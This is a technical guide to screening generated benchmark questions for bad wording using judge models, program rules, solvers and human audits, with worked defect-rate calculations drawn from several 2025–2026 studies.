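For the puzzle "Either Alice or Bob performs jazz. Alice performs jazz. Bob performs jazz.", a competent judge should quote "Either Alice or Bob" and write out its two readings, "at least one of them" and "exactly one of them". The puzzle has a solution only under the first reading, so the judge should answer "yes" to the second question, and the program then discards the puzzle. If the judge rejects many puzzles for this phrase, the builder should add "or both" to the template instead of discarding the puzzles one by one.

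The same prompt would pass the musicians puzzle with the misplaced "not", since that sentence is clear. To find the error, the judge needs to see the formula and be asked whether each sentence can reasonably be read as its clause. But a judge asked this should pass the puzzle about Alice and Bob if the clause is "A or B", since the inclusive reading matches. A builder who wants text that is both faithful and clear therefore needs both checks, preferably in separate calls.

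| The judge sees | "Either Alice or Bob …" | The misplaced "not" |
|---|---|---|
| the text | should reject | should keep |
| the text and the formula | should keep | should reject |
| the text, the formula and the answer | may explain away the ambiguity | may explain away the error |

Showing the judge the answer is risky because the judge can reason backwards from it. If it is told that the puzzle about Alice and Bob is satisfiable, it can conclude that "or" must be inclusive and that the text is fine. The model taking the test doesn't see the answer.

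There is some evidence for this risk. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six models judge whether AI agents had called the right software tools, and compared their verdicts with a program's. Showing the judges the reference answer lowered their agreement with the program by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues suspect these judges relied too heavily on the reference. The judges assessed tool calls rather than wording, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

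Seeing the formal statement can make a judge less accurate. Amster and colleagues scored their judges by averaging the share of faithful formal statements that a judge accepted and the share of faulty ones that it rejected. A judge scored 4.2 to 6.0 points higher when it compared the intended meaning with a blind English description of the formal statement than with the statement itself. Most of the gain came from fewer false rejections. Adding the formal statement next to the description lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

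A blind description requires an extra call, which may not be worthwhile with a strong judge. In a version where the judge saw both the description and the formal statement, the benefit was up to 27 points for the weakest of four judges and zero for the strongest.

### How to ask

Better instructions also help. Amster and colleagues gave a judge a list of harmless rewrites, such as a double negation, and a list of errors to look for, such as a wrong constant. This change alone raised the judge's score by 3 to 5 points. For logic puzzles, the list of harmless rewrites should include "not C or B" reworded as "if C, then B", or the judge may reject good sentences because they look different from their clauses.

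Verma and colleagues found that separate criteria for each part of the verdict raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points for one combination of judge and tested model. The benefit was smaller for a second combination, and the criteria did harm on hard tasks. Asking judges to reason step by step made a difference of at most 0.3 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also made almost no difference.

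The judge can give a score or answer yes or no. Xu and colleagues have it score each item on four qualities, including whether the reasoning supports the conclusion, and remove the item if any score is 2 or lower. The judge has to name a specific defect whenever it gives less than full marks, which makes its deductions easier to check. But scores need a cut-off, which the builder has to calibrate for each judge because one model may give a 3 where another gives a 4. A yes-or-no question about one specific fault doesn't need a cut-off.

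The builder also has to decide how the judge should answer when it is unsure. Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026), in *CLAIMDB*, told their judges to answer "no" if they were unsure whether a claim's label was correct, so doubtful claims were rejected. The right default depends on which answer rejects the claim. The judges were also asked whether a claim gives away technical details of the database. A "yes" to that question is the bad answer, so "if unsure, answer no" would keep doubtful claims.

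### A panel that removed 14%

ClaimDB tests whether models can check claims against large databases. Theologitis and colleagues started with questions that people had already paired with database queries and ran the queries to get the answers. GPT-5 then wrote claims that each answer supports or contradicts, and others that the database can't settle.

Three small models judged the claims: Microsoft's Phi-4, xAI's Grok 3 Mini and Mistral Small. Theologitis and colleagues left out OpenAI's models because models tend to prefer their own writing. Each judge received the original question, its answer, the claim and the label, and checked whether the label was correct and whether the claim made sense on its own. For example, a claim that mentions "the question above" fails, because the model taking the test isn't given that question. For claims that the database can't settle, the judges also checked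 for leaked column names and similar problems. An objection from any judge was enough to discard a claim.

The panel removed about 14% of the claims. To test the panel, Theologitis and colleagues had people check 150 claims, and the panel caught all four that people considered bad. Four is too few to show that it catches nearly all bad claims, since a panel that catches only half of them would still have a 6% chance of catching all four.

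The panel also seems to have discarded many good claims. People found no wrong labels among the 150, but the panel flagged 5.6% of claims in the full set for wrong labels, so most of those flags were probably false alarms. Theologitis and colleagues accepted this deliberately, and they still had plenty of claims left, more than 53,000.

The judges could not find errors in the queries because they were instructed to treat the original answer as true. In an example from Theologitis and colleagues, the question is about the oldest mayor of Seattle, but its query looks up Portland. Every claim based on the answer would be about the wrong city, and the panel would still approve the claims.

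### Five checks on a maths question

Shen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, built a filter called MathQ-Verify for maths questions that models have written. It sees only the text and never needs the answer. A model first splits the question into its separate conditions and its goal, and then checks for five kinds of fault:

| Stage | Example of a fault |
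|---|---|
| Stray instructions | The text includes "please rewrite" or gives away the answer. |
| Language | A spelling mistake or broken formula makes the text hard to read. |
| Single conditions | A shape has a negative area. |
| Conflicts between conditions | A whole number *x* is even, but *x* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. |
| Missing information | The question asks for the sum of a polygon's angles but not how many sides it has. |

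A question must pass all five checks. OpenAI's o4-mini classified 79.2% of questions correctly with this procedure, compared with 73.3% when Shen and colleagues asked it only whether each question was correct. Removing the language check reduced performance the most.

These stages need changes before they can filter logic puzzles. The fourth would reject every impossible puzzle whose contradiction the judge detects. The benchmark would then contain far too few impossible puzzles, and only those whose contradiction the judge missed. The fifth stage causes the same problem when "uncertain" is a legitimate answer.

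To test the filter, Shen and colleagues made ValiMath, a set of 2,147 model-written questions. Mathematicians judged 1,299 of them sound and 848 flawed. The flawed share is high because Shen and colleagues picked questions that another model had labeled wrong.

They also tried panels of up to five models. The first model in each panel was DeepSeek-R1 and the second was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Rule for keeping a question | Sound questions kept | Flawed questions kept | Residual defect rate |
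|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 approves | 895 | 137 | 13.3% |
| At least one of two models approves | 1,029 | 208 | 16.8% |
| Both of two models approve | 815 | 95 | 10.4% |
| All of three models approve | 799 | 75 | 8.6% |
| All of five models approve | 660 | 54 | 7.6% |

The residual defect rate is the share of flawed questions among those the filter keeps. Going from three models to five removed another 21 flawed questions but also 139 sound ones. Shen and colleagues recommend using two models and keeping a question only if both approve it.

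Judges from different companies share mistakes, as the readers in round-trip checks do, so adding a second judge helps less than one might hope. The table implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 166 flawed questions. DeepSeek-R1 also approved 95 of them, compared with about 27 if the two judges' mistakes were independent.

The share of flawed questions left after filtering also depends on how many were flawed to begin with. If only 6% were flawed and DeepSeek-R1 made mistakes at the same rates, about 1.5% of the questions it kept would be flawed. It would still discard 31% of the sound ones. The models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

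### After a rejection

The simplest response to a rejection is to discard the question and generate another. If the judge rejects long puzzles more often, the builder can generate more of them to compensate, although those that pass may still have simpler wording than those it rejects.

The builder can instead keep the formula and have the writer model reword the question. This saves the question but gives bad wording more chances to pass the judge. DeepSeek-R1 approved 16% of the flawed questions in ValiMath. If the writer gets the same clause wrong every time and the judge has a 16% chance of approving each version, the chance that it approves at least one of three versions is 41%. Showing the writer the judge's reason for rejecting a version may help it fix the error, or only help it find flawed wording that the judge approves.

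Limiting retries and then using a template sentence, as in the 2-SAT stories, avoids endless attempts and guarantees that the question is kept. The builder should record which sentences came from the template, because they may be easier than the rest.

A builder who is losing too many good questions can add a second check to review the rejections. *Theoria* (2026) describes a "pedantry filter" for judges that check mathematical reasoning. The judge must list each objection separately, and the filter cancels the rejection only if every objection is pedantic. Using this filter on generated questions would still be safe for the answer key, because restored questions keep their original labels.

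### Rules that need no model

Ordinary programs can find many crude faults faster and more reliably than a judge model:

| Fault | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| missing value | "If None performs jazz, Alice performs jazz." | Look for "None", empty slots and unfilled placeholders. |
| truncation | The text stops at "If Carol performs". | Compare the number of conditions with the number of clauses, and check that the last sentence is complete. |
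| leaked variable name | "If x(2,0) holds, Dr. Brown has project 1." | Search the text for the symbols in the formula. |
| undefined reference | A condition mentions Dana, who is not in the story. | Compare the names in the conditions with those in the story. |
| non-unique description | A condition mentions Dr. Brown, but the story has two people of that name. | Count how many people or things fit each description. |

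Rules produce false rejections too. Programs often write "nan" for a missing number, but a rule that searches for those three letters anywhere in the text will reject every puzzle that mentions bananas. Xu and colleagues wanted to check that quotations from a law were real, but their model often joined two genuine passages and left out the words between them. A search for the whole quotation would have failed, so their program also looks for each fragment separately.

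Some rules can use the solver. If a puzzle contains conditions like "either A or B", the builder can solve it once with every such "or" inclusive and once with every one exclusive. The rule rejects the puzzle if the answers differ. If they are the same, no mixture of the two readings can change whether the puzzle is satisfiable, because each exclusive reading only adds a restriction. This check doesn't work when the "or" is inside the "if" part of a rule, and it can only find ambiguities that the builder already knows about.

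*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) introduced an early rule for non-unique descriptions, for about a million generated questions about computer-drawn pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. One example is "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" If several cubes are to the right of the sphere, the question is ill-posed, because "the cube" could mean any of them. If the picture contains only one cube, the question has a clear answer but is degenerate, because a model can answer it while ignoring the sphere.

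Each question in CLEVR comes from a small program that runs on a complete list of the objects in the picture. The example program finds the sphere, then everything to its right, then the cubes among those objects. A function called "unique" then checks that exactly one object is left and flags the question as ill-posed if not.

Most random combinations of shapes, colors and positions give bad questions, so generating them all and rejecting the bad ones would have taken too long. Johnson and colleagues built each question step by step and abandoned it early if it could not lead to a good one. If a picture had no spheres, for instance, the program never tried a question about what is to the right of the sphere. They also left small gaps between the objects' positions, so that readers would seldom have to judge borderline cases of "right of" or "behind".

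### When descriptions fit more than one thing

Uniqueness is harder to check outside such a small world. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) generates questions that describe something without naming it and ask for a calculation about it. For example, a question may describe Mount Fuji through a few facts and ask for the air pressure at its summit. A program computes the answer from a public database before a language model writes the question. Further checks reject a question if rerunning the calculation gives a different answer, if the text reveals the name or the answer, or if the question is ambiguous.

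People then reviewed 354 of the questions and considered only 76% valid. Of the 86 invalid ones, 30 relied on wrong or outdated data, and 24 had descriptions that were ambiguous or fitted more than one thing, despite the check for ambiguity. In another 19, the model had made something up. For example, the database recorded that a compound had been found in an organism, but the model wrote that the organism produces it. Rerunning the calculation can't reveal such an error because the answer is the same either way.

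DRBencher also has a difficulty filter, which discards questions that a model can already solve. Lee and colleagues replaced the model in this filter, gpt-oss-120b, with Llama 4 Maverick. Eighty-nine questions passed both versions of the filter, and each had the same answer in both sets. This agreement is expected, because the filters can only reject questions and not change their answers, and it doesn't show whether the questions are clear.

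A difficulty filter can raise the share of badly worded questions, because defective questions look difficult and tend to survive. Suppose 6% of questions are defective, and the filter keeps 90% of those but only 20% of the sound ones. Defective questions then make up 22% of the remaining set. Builders should check the wording again after selecting for difficulty.

### A fault that looked like a discovery

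*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes how a truncation error produced a convincing but false result. The study tested whether judge models could tell a factual answer from a made-up one. One judge, GLM, chose correctly 96% of the time in English but only 64% in Turkish. The gap seemed real because it persisted when Ballı increased the sample from 50 items to 500 and disappeared when another model wrote the Turkish answers.

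The real cause was a setting that limited output to five tokens, the word fragments that models write in. This was enough for a judge to answer "A" or "B", but the same limit applied to the model that wrote the Turkish answers. 81% of its made-up answers were the start of a phrase such as "Of course", cut off after a few letters. Another 12% were identical to the factual answer, so no judge could have told them apart.

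Ballı found the problem by reading twenty items. With a higher limit, GLM's accuracy on these items rose to 100%.

Simple statistics would have revealed the fault earlier. The truncated answers averaged two words, while those from the other model averaged 47. Ballı recommends reporting the average length, exact repeats and fragments for every model, language and prompt, and reading 15 to 20 raw items from each. Reading 20 items gives about a 99% chance of seeing a fault that affects one item in five, but only an 18% chance if it affects one in a hundred.

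A program finds such faults more easily when the intended relation between each text and its source is known. In another test, Ballı had a program change a number in 30 of 50 sentences and deliberately leave the other 20 unchanged. Comparing each sentence with its original identified all 20. A program can check generated puzzles in the same way, because the number of conditions and the names that belong in them are known.

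### Cheap checks first

If a question has to pass every filter, and each filter assesses each question on its own, the order of the filters affects how much compute is needed but not which questions survive. The builder should therefore run the simple rules first, then a small judge model, and use a strong judge only on what remains.

The savings depend on how much the early filters reject. Suppose a strong judge costs 5 cents per question and a small one a tenth of a cent. Using the strong judge on 100,000 questions costs $5,000. If rules remove 5% of the questions and a small judge removes 14% of the rest, the total is still about $4,200, because most questions reach the strong judge. If the small judge is as strict as DeepSeek-R1 was on ValiMath and rejects 52% instead, the total falls to about $2,400, but the builder may lose many good questions.

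Using the strong judge on a sample is much cheaper. Xu and colleagues do this after their program has checked the quotations. Checking a sample can provide an estimate of the defect rate, but it removes only the bad questions in that sample. It is most useful when the faults share a cause, such as a bad template, because the builder can then correct the template and regenerate all its questions.

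## How often judge models catch bad wording

Three numbers determine how many bad questions remain after a judge model has filtered a benchmark:

- *p*, the share of questions that are defective before filtering
- *r*, the share of defective questions that the judge catches
- *f*, the share of sound questions that the judge wrongly rejects

The residual defect rate is then:

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

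### A clinician's audit

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) had a language model write medical questions and answers to train other models. One clinician checked 60 items from an early version and rejected 10. Two judge models rated the same items on five criteria, including safety and clarity, and an item failed if any rating was negative.

| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
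|---|---|---|
| Bad items caught | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Sound items kept | 33 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| Bad items among those kept | 1 of 34 (2.9%) | 2 of 41 (4.9%) |

For Gemini, *p* is 10/60, *r* is 9/10 and *f* is 17/50, so the formula gives the 2.9% in the table. Without a filter, the rate would have been 16.7%. The filter also removed 17 sound items, almost twice the number of bad ones it removed.

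Ten bad items are too few to estimate a catch rate reliably. A judge that catches nine of them could have a true catch rate as low as 56%, which would leave a residual defect rate of about 12%.

The clinician's rejections also cover much more than wording, including factual errors and unsafe advice. The judges did far worse on ambiguity alone. The clinician flagged 10 items as ambiguous (not the same 10 as the rejected ones), and Gemini found five of them and Gemma three. The published agreement statistics imply that Gemini also flagged two items the clinician considered clear, while Gemma flagged no clear items. With ambiguity flags as the only filter, 9.4% of the items Gemini kept and 12.3% of those Gemma kept would still have been ambiguous.

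Because judges miss many ambiguous items, the share they flag is probably lower than the true share. In random samples from the later version of the data, Gemini flagged 3.2% of items as ambiguous and Gemma flagged 2.5%. If they still catch only 50% and 30% of ambiguous items, respectively, and few of their flags are false alarms, the true share is about 6% to 8%.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. If 10 items are bad and 50 are sound, the odds of a bad item are 1 to 5. A filter multiplies these odds by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*). For Gemini's full screen this factor is 0.15, so the odds fall to about 1 to 33. For its ambiguity flags the factor is 0.52, so the odds fall to about 1 to 10. A judge that rejects sound and bad items equally often has a factor of 1, so it shrinks the benchmark without changing the odds.

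### Statements that a proof checker shows to be wrong

One clinician's opinion is an uncertain standard. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify some defective items without relying on anyone's opinion. Models translated maths problems into Lean, a proof-checking language, with a slot for the answer. If a problem has only one right answer but Lean accepts proofs for two different values, the translation must be wrong.

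In one example, children share 12 candies, each child gets 4, and the question is how many children there are. The translation leaves out the 4 and requires only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepts both 3 and 6.

Lin and colleagues collected 225 such statements and gave each one, with the original problem, to two judge models. GPT-6 Astra labeled 207 of them unfaithful (92%), and Gemini 3.7 Flash labeled 188 (84%). Seventeen statements passed both judges.

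Some errors the judges missed are easy to see once pointed out. In one problem, a walk takes four hours, including *t* minutes in a coffee shop. The translation adds *t* to the walking time in hours without converting it from minutes.

Lin and colleagues followed up on the 17 statements that both judges had passed. For each one, they told the judges that the problem has a unique answer but Lean had accepted two, and asked why they had judged the statement faithful. Both judges changed all 17 verdicts.

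These reversals are weaker evidence than they seem, because the follow-up practically gives away the answer. A judge can conclude from the two accepted values that the statement is wrong without finding the error. The judges may also have reversed their verdicts only because they were challenged. To rule this out, Lin and colleagues would have had to send the same challenge about some sound statements. If the judges had reversed those verdicts too, the reversals would not show that they had found an error. A better follow-up would ask the judge to quote the faulty part, so that a person could check it.

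None of this casts doubt on the 17 statements being wrong, because the evidence for that is the two proofs. But the follow-up can't fix a filter, because a builder doesn't know which of the approved items are defective, and challenging the judge on all of them might make it reject many sound ones.

The test also doesn't measure false rejections, because all 225 statements were defective. A judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The sample also could not include wrong translations that allow only one answer.

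### Judges on a mix of sound and faulty translations

*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people review Lean statements. In its evaluation, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B judged 1,487 statements, most of which had human labels. The model was 84.5% accurate and caught 87.2% of the unfaithful statements. It also flagged about 20% of the faithful ones, a rate calculated here from the published figures.

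The judge was 84.5% accurate, but about 20% of the statements it passed were unfaithful. Before filtering, about 61% were unfaithful.

The judge's flags were much less reliable on difficult material. On textbook exercises, 90.5% of the statements it flagged were actually unfaithful, compared with 51.3% (40 out of 78) on graduate-level mathematics. Some of this difference could arise because the two sources contain different shares of unfaithful statements.

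Some kinds of error are also easier to catch than others. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had models translate logic problems into Lean and prove the conclusions. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" in the conclusion as a design that Max adores. The result was consistent, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, missed the change. GPT-5 more often added premises that weren't in its earlier translation, and an ordinary program found 107 such cases by comparing the two versions.

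All three studies test translation from prose into formal language. Their judges compare a text with a formal statement, as a judge of rendered questions would, but the faults differ from those in rendered questions, where a fluent English sentence may have a "not" in the wrong place. Bad translations may mix up units or leave a formula too weak. Catch rates could be higher or lower for rendered questions, so these figures are only indirect evidence.

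### A judge that nobody had checked

In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) examined a judge already in everyday use. Their system generated questions about a table of telecom customers, other models wrote a database query to answer each one, and GPT-4o mini judged whether the query fitted the question.

Two of the researchers checked 234 question-query pairs, mostly ones that the judge had flagged. They considered 192 sound and 42 faulty. The judge had rejected 148 of the sound pairs (77.1%) and passed 6 of the faulty ones.

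The sample contains so many flagged pairs that the 77.1% is not the judge's usual rate of false rejection. Liu and colleagues also checked 200 random pairs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The judge scored 0.04 on the first sample and 0.42 on the random one, which is still poor for the last check in a pipeline.

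In about two thirds of the false rejections, the judge treated only the codes A to D as valid in a table column that also contains E and "z". It was given the first ten rows of each query's result, and it rejected queries for including E or "z" even though the questions did not require excluding them.

Hiding the result rows from the judge almost eliminated these false rejections but made it miss far more faulty pairs:

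| | Sound pairs rejected | Faulty pairs missed | Faulty share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, with result rows | 77% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini, without result rows | 7% | 60% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with result rows | 5% | 36% | 8% |

GPT-4o mini leaves the same residual defect rate with or without the rows, but it keeps about four times as many sound pairs without them. A builder choosing between filters therefore needs to know both *f* and the residual rate.

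Two stronger judges, Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.7, had kappas of 0.72 and 0.71 on the difficult sample, and 0.94 and 0.93 on the random one. A judge that does well on one dataset may do worse on another. When Liu and colleagues ran the judges on 106 questions about a financial database, with queries written by experts, GPT-5.4 mini's false rejection rate rose from 4.7% to 17.0%, and Claude Opus 4.7's rose from 1.6% to 7.5%.

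On the financial questions, the researchers reviewed the 65 items that at least one judge had flagged. They found 27 wrong queries, 16 ambiguous questions and 22 false alarms. One question was about the oldest person, but the expert's query returned the youngest. Qwen flagged 85% of the 27 wrong queries, but its real catch rate is probably lower, because nobody looked for errors among the items that all four judges had passed.

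### Unclear tasks and ambiguous questions

Judging a query against a question mainly tests whether the two match. Other studies test whether models can recognise unclear text on its own.

In *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 rewrote short programming tasks to make them ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, and five researchers checked the rewrites. Seven models then classified 300 original and 300 altered tasks as clear or unclear.

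The scores, which ranged from −0.10 to 0.47, are correlations between the verdicts and the truth, so guessing gets 0 and a perfect judge gets 1. On an even mix of flawed and sound items, a correlation of 0.47 means about 74% of verdicts are correct if the model makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Almost all the models were worse at identifying ambiguity than contradictions or missing information. When Larbi and colleagues asked the models to explain what was wrong, the explanations were nearly always unclear or irrelevant, so some of the correct verdicts may have been lucky.

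The models tested were older ones, including GPT-4 and Code Llama, and current models would probably do better. Some of the planted faults are also unrealistic. One altered task describes a triangular prism as a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", which few people would write by accident.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, again mostly older ones, on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of which people had labeled ambiguous. A question like "Who was the president?" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify a year. Su and Cardie asked the models whether each question was ambiguous. Separately, they asked the models to answer the questions and counted how often the models requested clarification.

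| Model | Ambiguous questions flagged | Clear questions flagged | Ambiguous questions on which the model requested clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but answer anyway. The second claim, that they answer anyway, is clearly right, so a builder can't assume a question is clear just because no model asked for clarification. The builder has to ask about the wording directly.

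GPT-4.1 flagged three quarters of the ambiguous questions, but much of that apparent success came from a tendency to answer "ambiguous". It also flagged half of the clear questions and 52.2% of the more specific versions that people had written to remove the ambiguity.

The formula puts these studies' results on a common scale. The last column gives the defect rate that would remain after each judge's filtering if 6% of the items were defective to begin with and the judge's error rates stayed the same.

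| Task | Judge | Caught (*r*) | Wrongly rejected (*f*) | Residual defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any fault in medical items | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 90% | 34% | 1.0% |
| wrong translations into Lean | Qwen3.5-122B | 87% | 20% | 1.0% |
| wrong database queries | GPT-5.4 mini | 64% | 5% | 2.3% |
| ambiguous general-knowledge questions | GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 3.1% |
| ambiguous medical items | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 50% | 4% | 3.2% |

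Judge models seem to detect wrong content better than ambiguity. The comparison is rough because the models and materials differ. People also disagree about what counts as ambiguous, so some of the judge models' apparent mistakes may be reasonable judgments.

GPT-6 Astra, the strongest judge in any of these studies, is missing from the table because Lin and colleagues gave it no sound statements. None of the studies tests a model that strong on a mix of sound and badly worded puzzles, so for now, a builder who uses such a model as a judge has to measure its error rates.

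### Mistakes that the writer, judge and tested model share

A judge's average catch rate can be misleading if the judge tends to miss the kinds of mistakes that the writer model makes. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 puzzles are defective. Forty contain random slips, and the judge catches 90% of those. The other 20 come from a misreading that the judge shares with the writer, such as always treating "either … or" as inclusive, and the judge catches only 10% of those.

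That leaves 22 defective puzzles, 4 with random slips and 18 with defects from the shared habit. A builder who had tested the judge only on random slips would expect 6 to remain.

The tested models may have the same habit. A model that always reads "either … or" as inclusive matches the answer key on these puzzles, while one that reads it as exclusive loses marks. Suppose the judge also rejects 20% of the sound puzzles, leaving 752 sound and 22 defective ones. If the first model matches the key on 80% of the defective puzzles and the second on 30%, this difference alone raises the first model's overall score by about 1.4 percentage points relative to the second's.

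Judges' misses can overlap strongly, as they did in Lin and colleagues' results. Of the 225 wrong statements, Gemini passed 37 and GPT-6 Astra passed 17. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about three in common. All 17 that GPT-6 Astra passed were among Gemini's 37, so requiring both judges to approve would have caught no more errors than using GPT-6 Astra alone. The overlap weakens the filter whatever its cause, but it doesn't prove that the judges share a habit, since some errors may just be hard for any reader to spot.

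An overlap like this also makes agreement between judges a poor measure of success. GPT-6 Astra flagged 187 of the 188 statements that Gemini flagged. A builder who had only this comparison might conclude that GPT-6 Astra catches 99.5% of defects, but its real rate on these statements was 92%.

The easiest way to measure *r* is to plant known defects. A program can take sound puzzles and move a "not", replace "or" with "and", or delete a condition. The solver can then check which changes affect the answer. The builder mixes the altered puzzles with untouched ones and counts how many of each the judge rejects, which gives both *r* and *f*.

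However, the program creates the planted defects, so they can't show which of the writer model's habits the judge shares. To learn that, the builder needs defects that people have found in the writer's own text. A good test would use a writer and a judge from each of two companies, with each judge checking texts from both writers. If each judge misses more of the defects from its own company's writer, the judge and writer from the same company probably share habits.

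To check whether a model benefits from questions worded by its own company's model, the builder can have another company's model reword the same formulas, then rerun the test. If the tested model does markedly better on the original wording than on the new one, and its rivals don't, the original wording probably favored it.

### Sound questions that look bad because they are hard

A judge that can't follow a difficult question may reject it as badly worded, which makes the benchmark easier.

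The judge that Che and colleagues tested seems to have had this problem. Of 143 graduate-level statements, it flagged 38 that were faithful. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged at least 37% of the faithful statements at this level, compared with at most 16% of those from the other sources. Difficulty may not be the only reason for the gap, because different people labeled the sources by different rules.

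A filter that relies on a model's answers selects against hard questions more directly. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b answer each multiple-choice question eight times, and dropped the question if the model never gave the labeled answer. This removed 8.4% of the questions that had human labels. Using Qwen3.8-27B instead would have removed only 5.6%, so it would have kept at least a third of the questions that gpt-oss-120b dropped.

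This makes sense for training data whose labels may be wrong, but a benchmark with solver-verified labels has less to gain from it.

Even a moderate difference in rejection rates can change the scores. Suppose a benchmark has 500 easy and 500 hard puzzles, all sound, and the judge rejects 10% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. That leaves 450 easy and 300 hard puzzles. A model that solves 98% of the easy puzzles and 70% of the hard ones scores 84.0% before filtering and 86.8% afterwards.

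To measure false rejections, people have to read some of the rejected questions. They should also read some that the judge kept, in random order and without knowing the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge rejects 300 of 1,000 questions. In the samples, people find that 80% of the rejected questions are sound and 2% of the kept ones are defective. The estimates for the whole set are then:

| | Sound | Defective |
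|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 240 | 60 |
| Kept | 686 | 14 |

The judge rejected 60 of the 74 defective questions, so *r* is 81%. It also rejected 240 of the 926 questions without defects, so *f* is 26%. Reading only the rejected questions would have revealed the 240 false rejections but not the 14 defective questions that the judge missed.

The builder should calculate *f* separately for short and long puzzles, or for whatever else makes the formulas difficult. Testing the judge on template puzzles takes less work. If someone has proofread the sentence patterns, the text is sound at any length, so every rejection for bad wording is a mistake. A judge that rejects 3% of template puzzles with 5 clauses and 30% of those with 50 is reacting to length.

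Finally, the builder can run the tested models on the sound questions that the judge rejected. If the models do much worse on these than on the sound questions the judge kept, the filter has made the benchmark easier, and the builder can put the rejected sound questions back.

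## Finding bad questions from model answers and human audits

The answers that models give when they take the test can expose faults that every judge model missed when assessing a question's wording. On a sound question, stronger models should be right more often. A question is suspect if weak models match the answer key more often than strong ones, or if several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key.

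### Reading every question that a model misses

The simplest way to find bad questions from model answers is to read every question that a good model gets wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) did this with samples from 15 older benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave the questions to several frontier models and read each one that at least one model missed. They corrected the answer key if only the key was wrong, and removed the question if it was badly written. They call the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks.

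The auditors removed 26 of 300 questions from GSM8K and 86 of 250 from HotPotQA, a reading test. Wrong answer keys were much rarer. There was one in the GSM8K sample and four in the HotPotQA sample. One of the GSM8K questions starts with ten cow stalls and later divides cows among "the twenty stalls".

The method misses a bad question when every model's answer matches the key, for instance because they all read an ambiguous sentence the same way. Vendrow and colleagues therefore treat their counts as lower bounds.

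Reading the questions that models get wrong works best when models make few mistakes. The three frontier models that took 200 SATBench puzzles made four to six errors each, which leaves at most 18 puzzles to read. If models fail half the questions on a benchmark, someone has to read at least half of it, so it helps to know which questions to read first.

### Ranking questions by correlation

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, rank the questions as follows:

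1. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, and enter 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For GSM8K, the table covers 90 models and 997 questions.
2. For each pair of questions, they calculate the tetrachoric correlation, which measures how far success on one goes with success on the other.
3. They average each question's correlations with all the others.
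4. An expert reads the 50 most suspicious questions, those with the lowest averages.

Tetrachoric correlation assumes that each right or wrong answer reflects a hidden, continuous score for how well the model did on the question, and that the answer is right when this score passes some threshold. The tetrachoric correlation between two questions is the correlation between their hidden scores that would produce the observed counts of right and wrong answers.

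Here are made-up results for 80 models on three questions:

| | Right on question 2 | Wrong on question 2 | Right on question 3 | Wrong on question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on question 1 | 40 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Wrong on question 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

Of the 50 models that solve question 1, 40 also solve question 2, compared with 10 of the other 30. The correlation is positive, as it should be if both questions measure the same skill. But only 15 of those 50 models match the answer key on question 3, compared with 20 of the other 30, so questions 1 and 3 are negatively correlated. If question 3 correlates negatively with most of the other questions on the test, something is probably wrong with it.

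A sound question can also have low correlations if it tests a different skill from the rest, so a builder with several kinds of puzzle should analyse each kind separately.

Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks and measured precision at 50, the share of the 50 flagged questions that experts confirmed as flawed. The best result was 84% (42 of 50). On GSM8K, the expert found 16 flawed questions that the platinum revision had missed.

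Some of these flaws are in the grading. One question asks for a total in dollars, and the grader accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". Others are in the wording. A safety question asks for a character who is a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" is slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds got better marks.

A judge model can save the experts time by making a first pass. It uses the question, the answer key and several models' answers to decide whether the question is valid, and gives a short reason for the expert to check. When Truong and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's o1 on 100 GSM8K questions, 98% of its objections were correct. But all but two of the about 30 flawed questions had grading problems, so the test provides very little evidence about how well o1 detects bad wording.

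### Does the choice of statistic matter?

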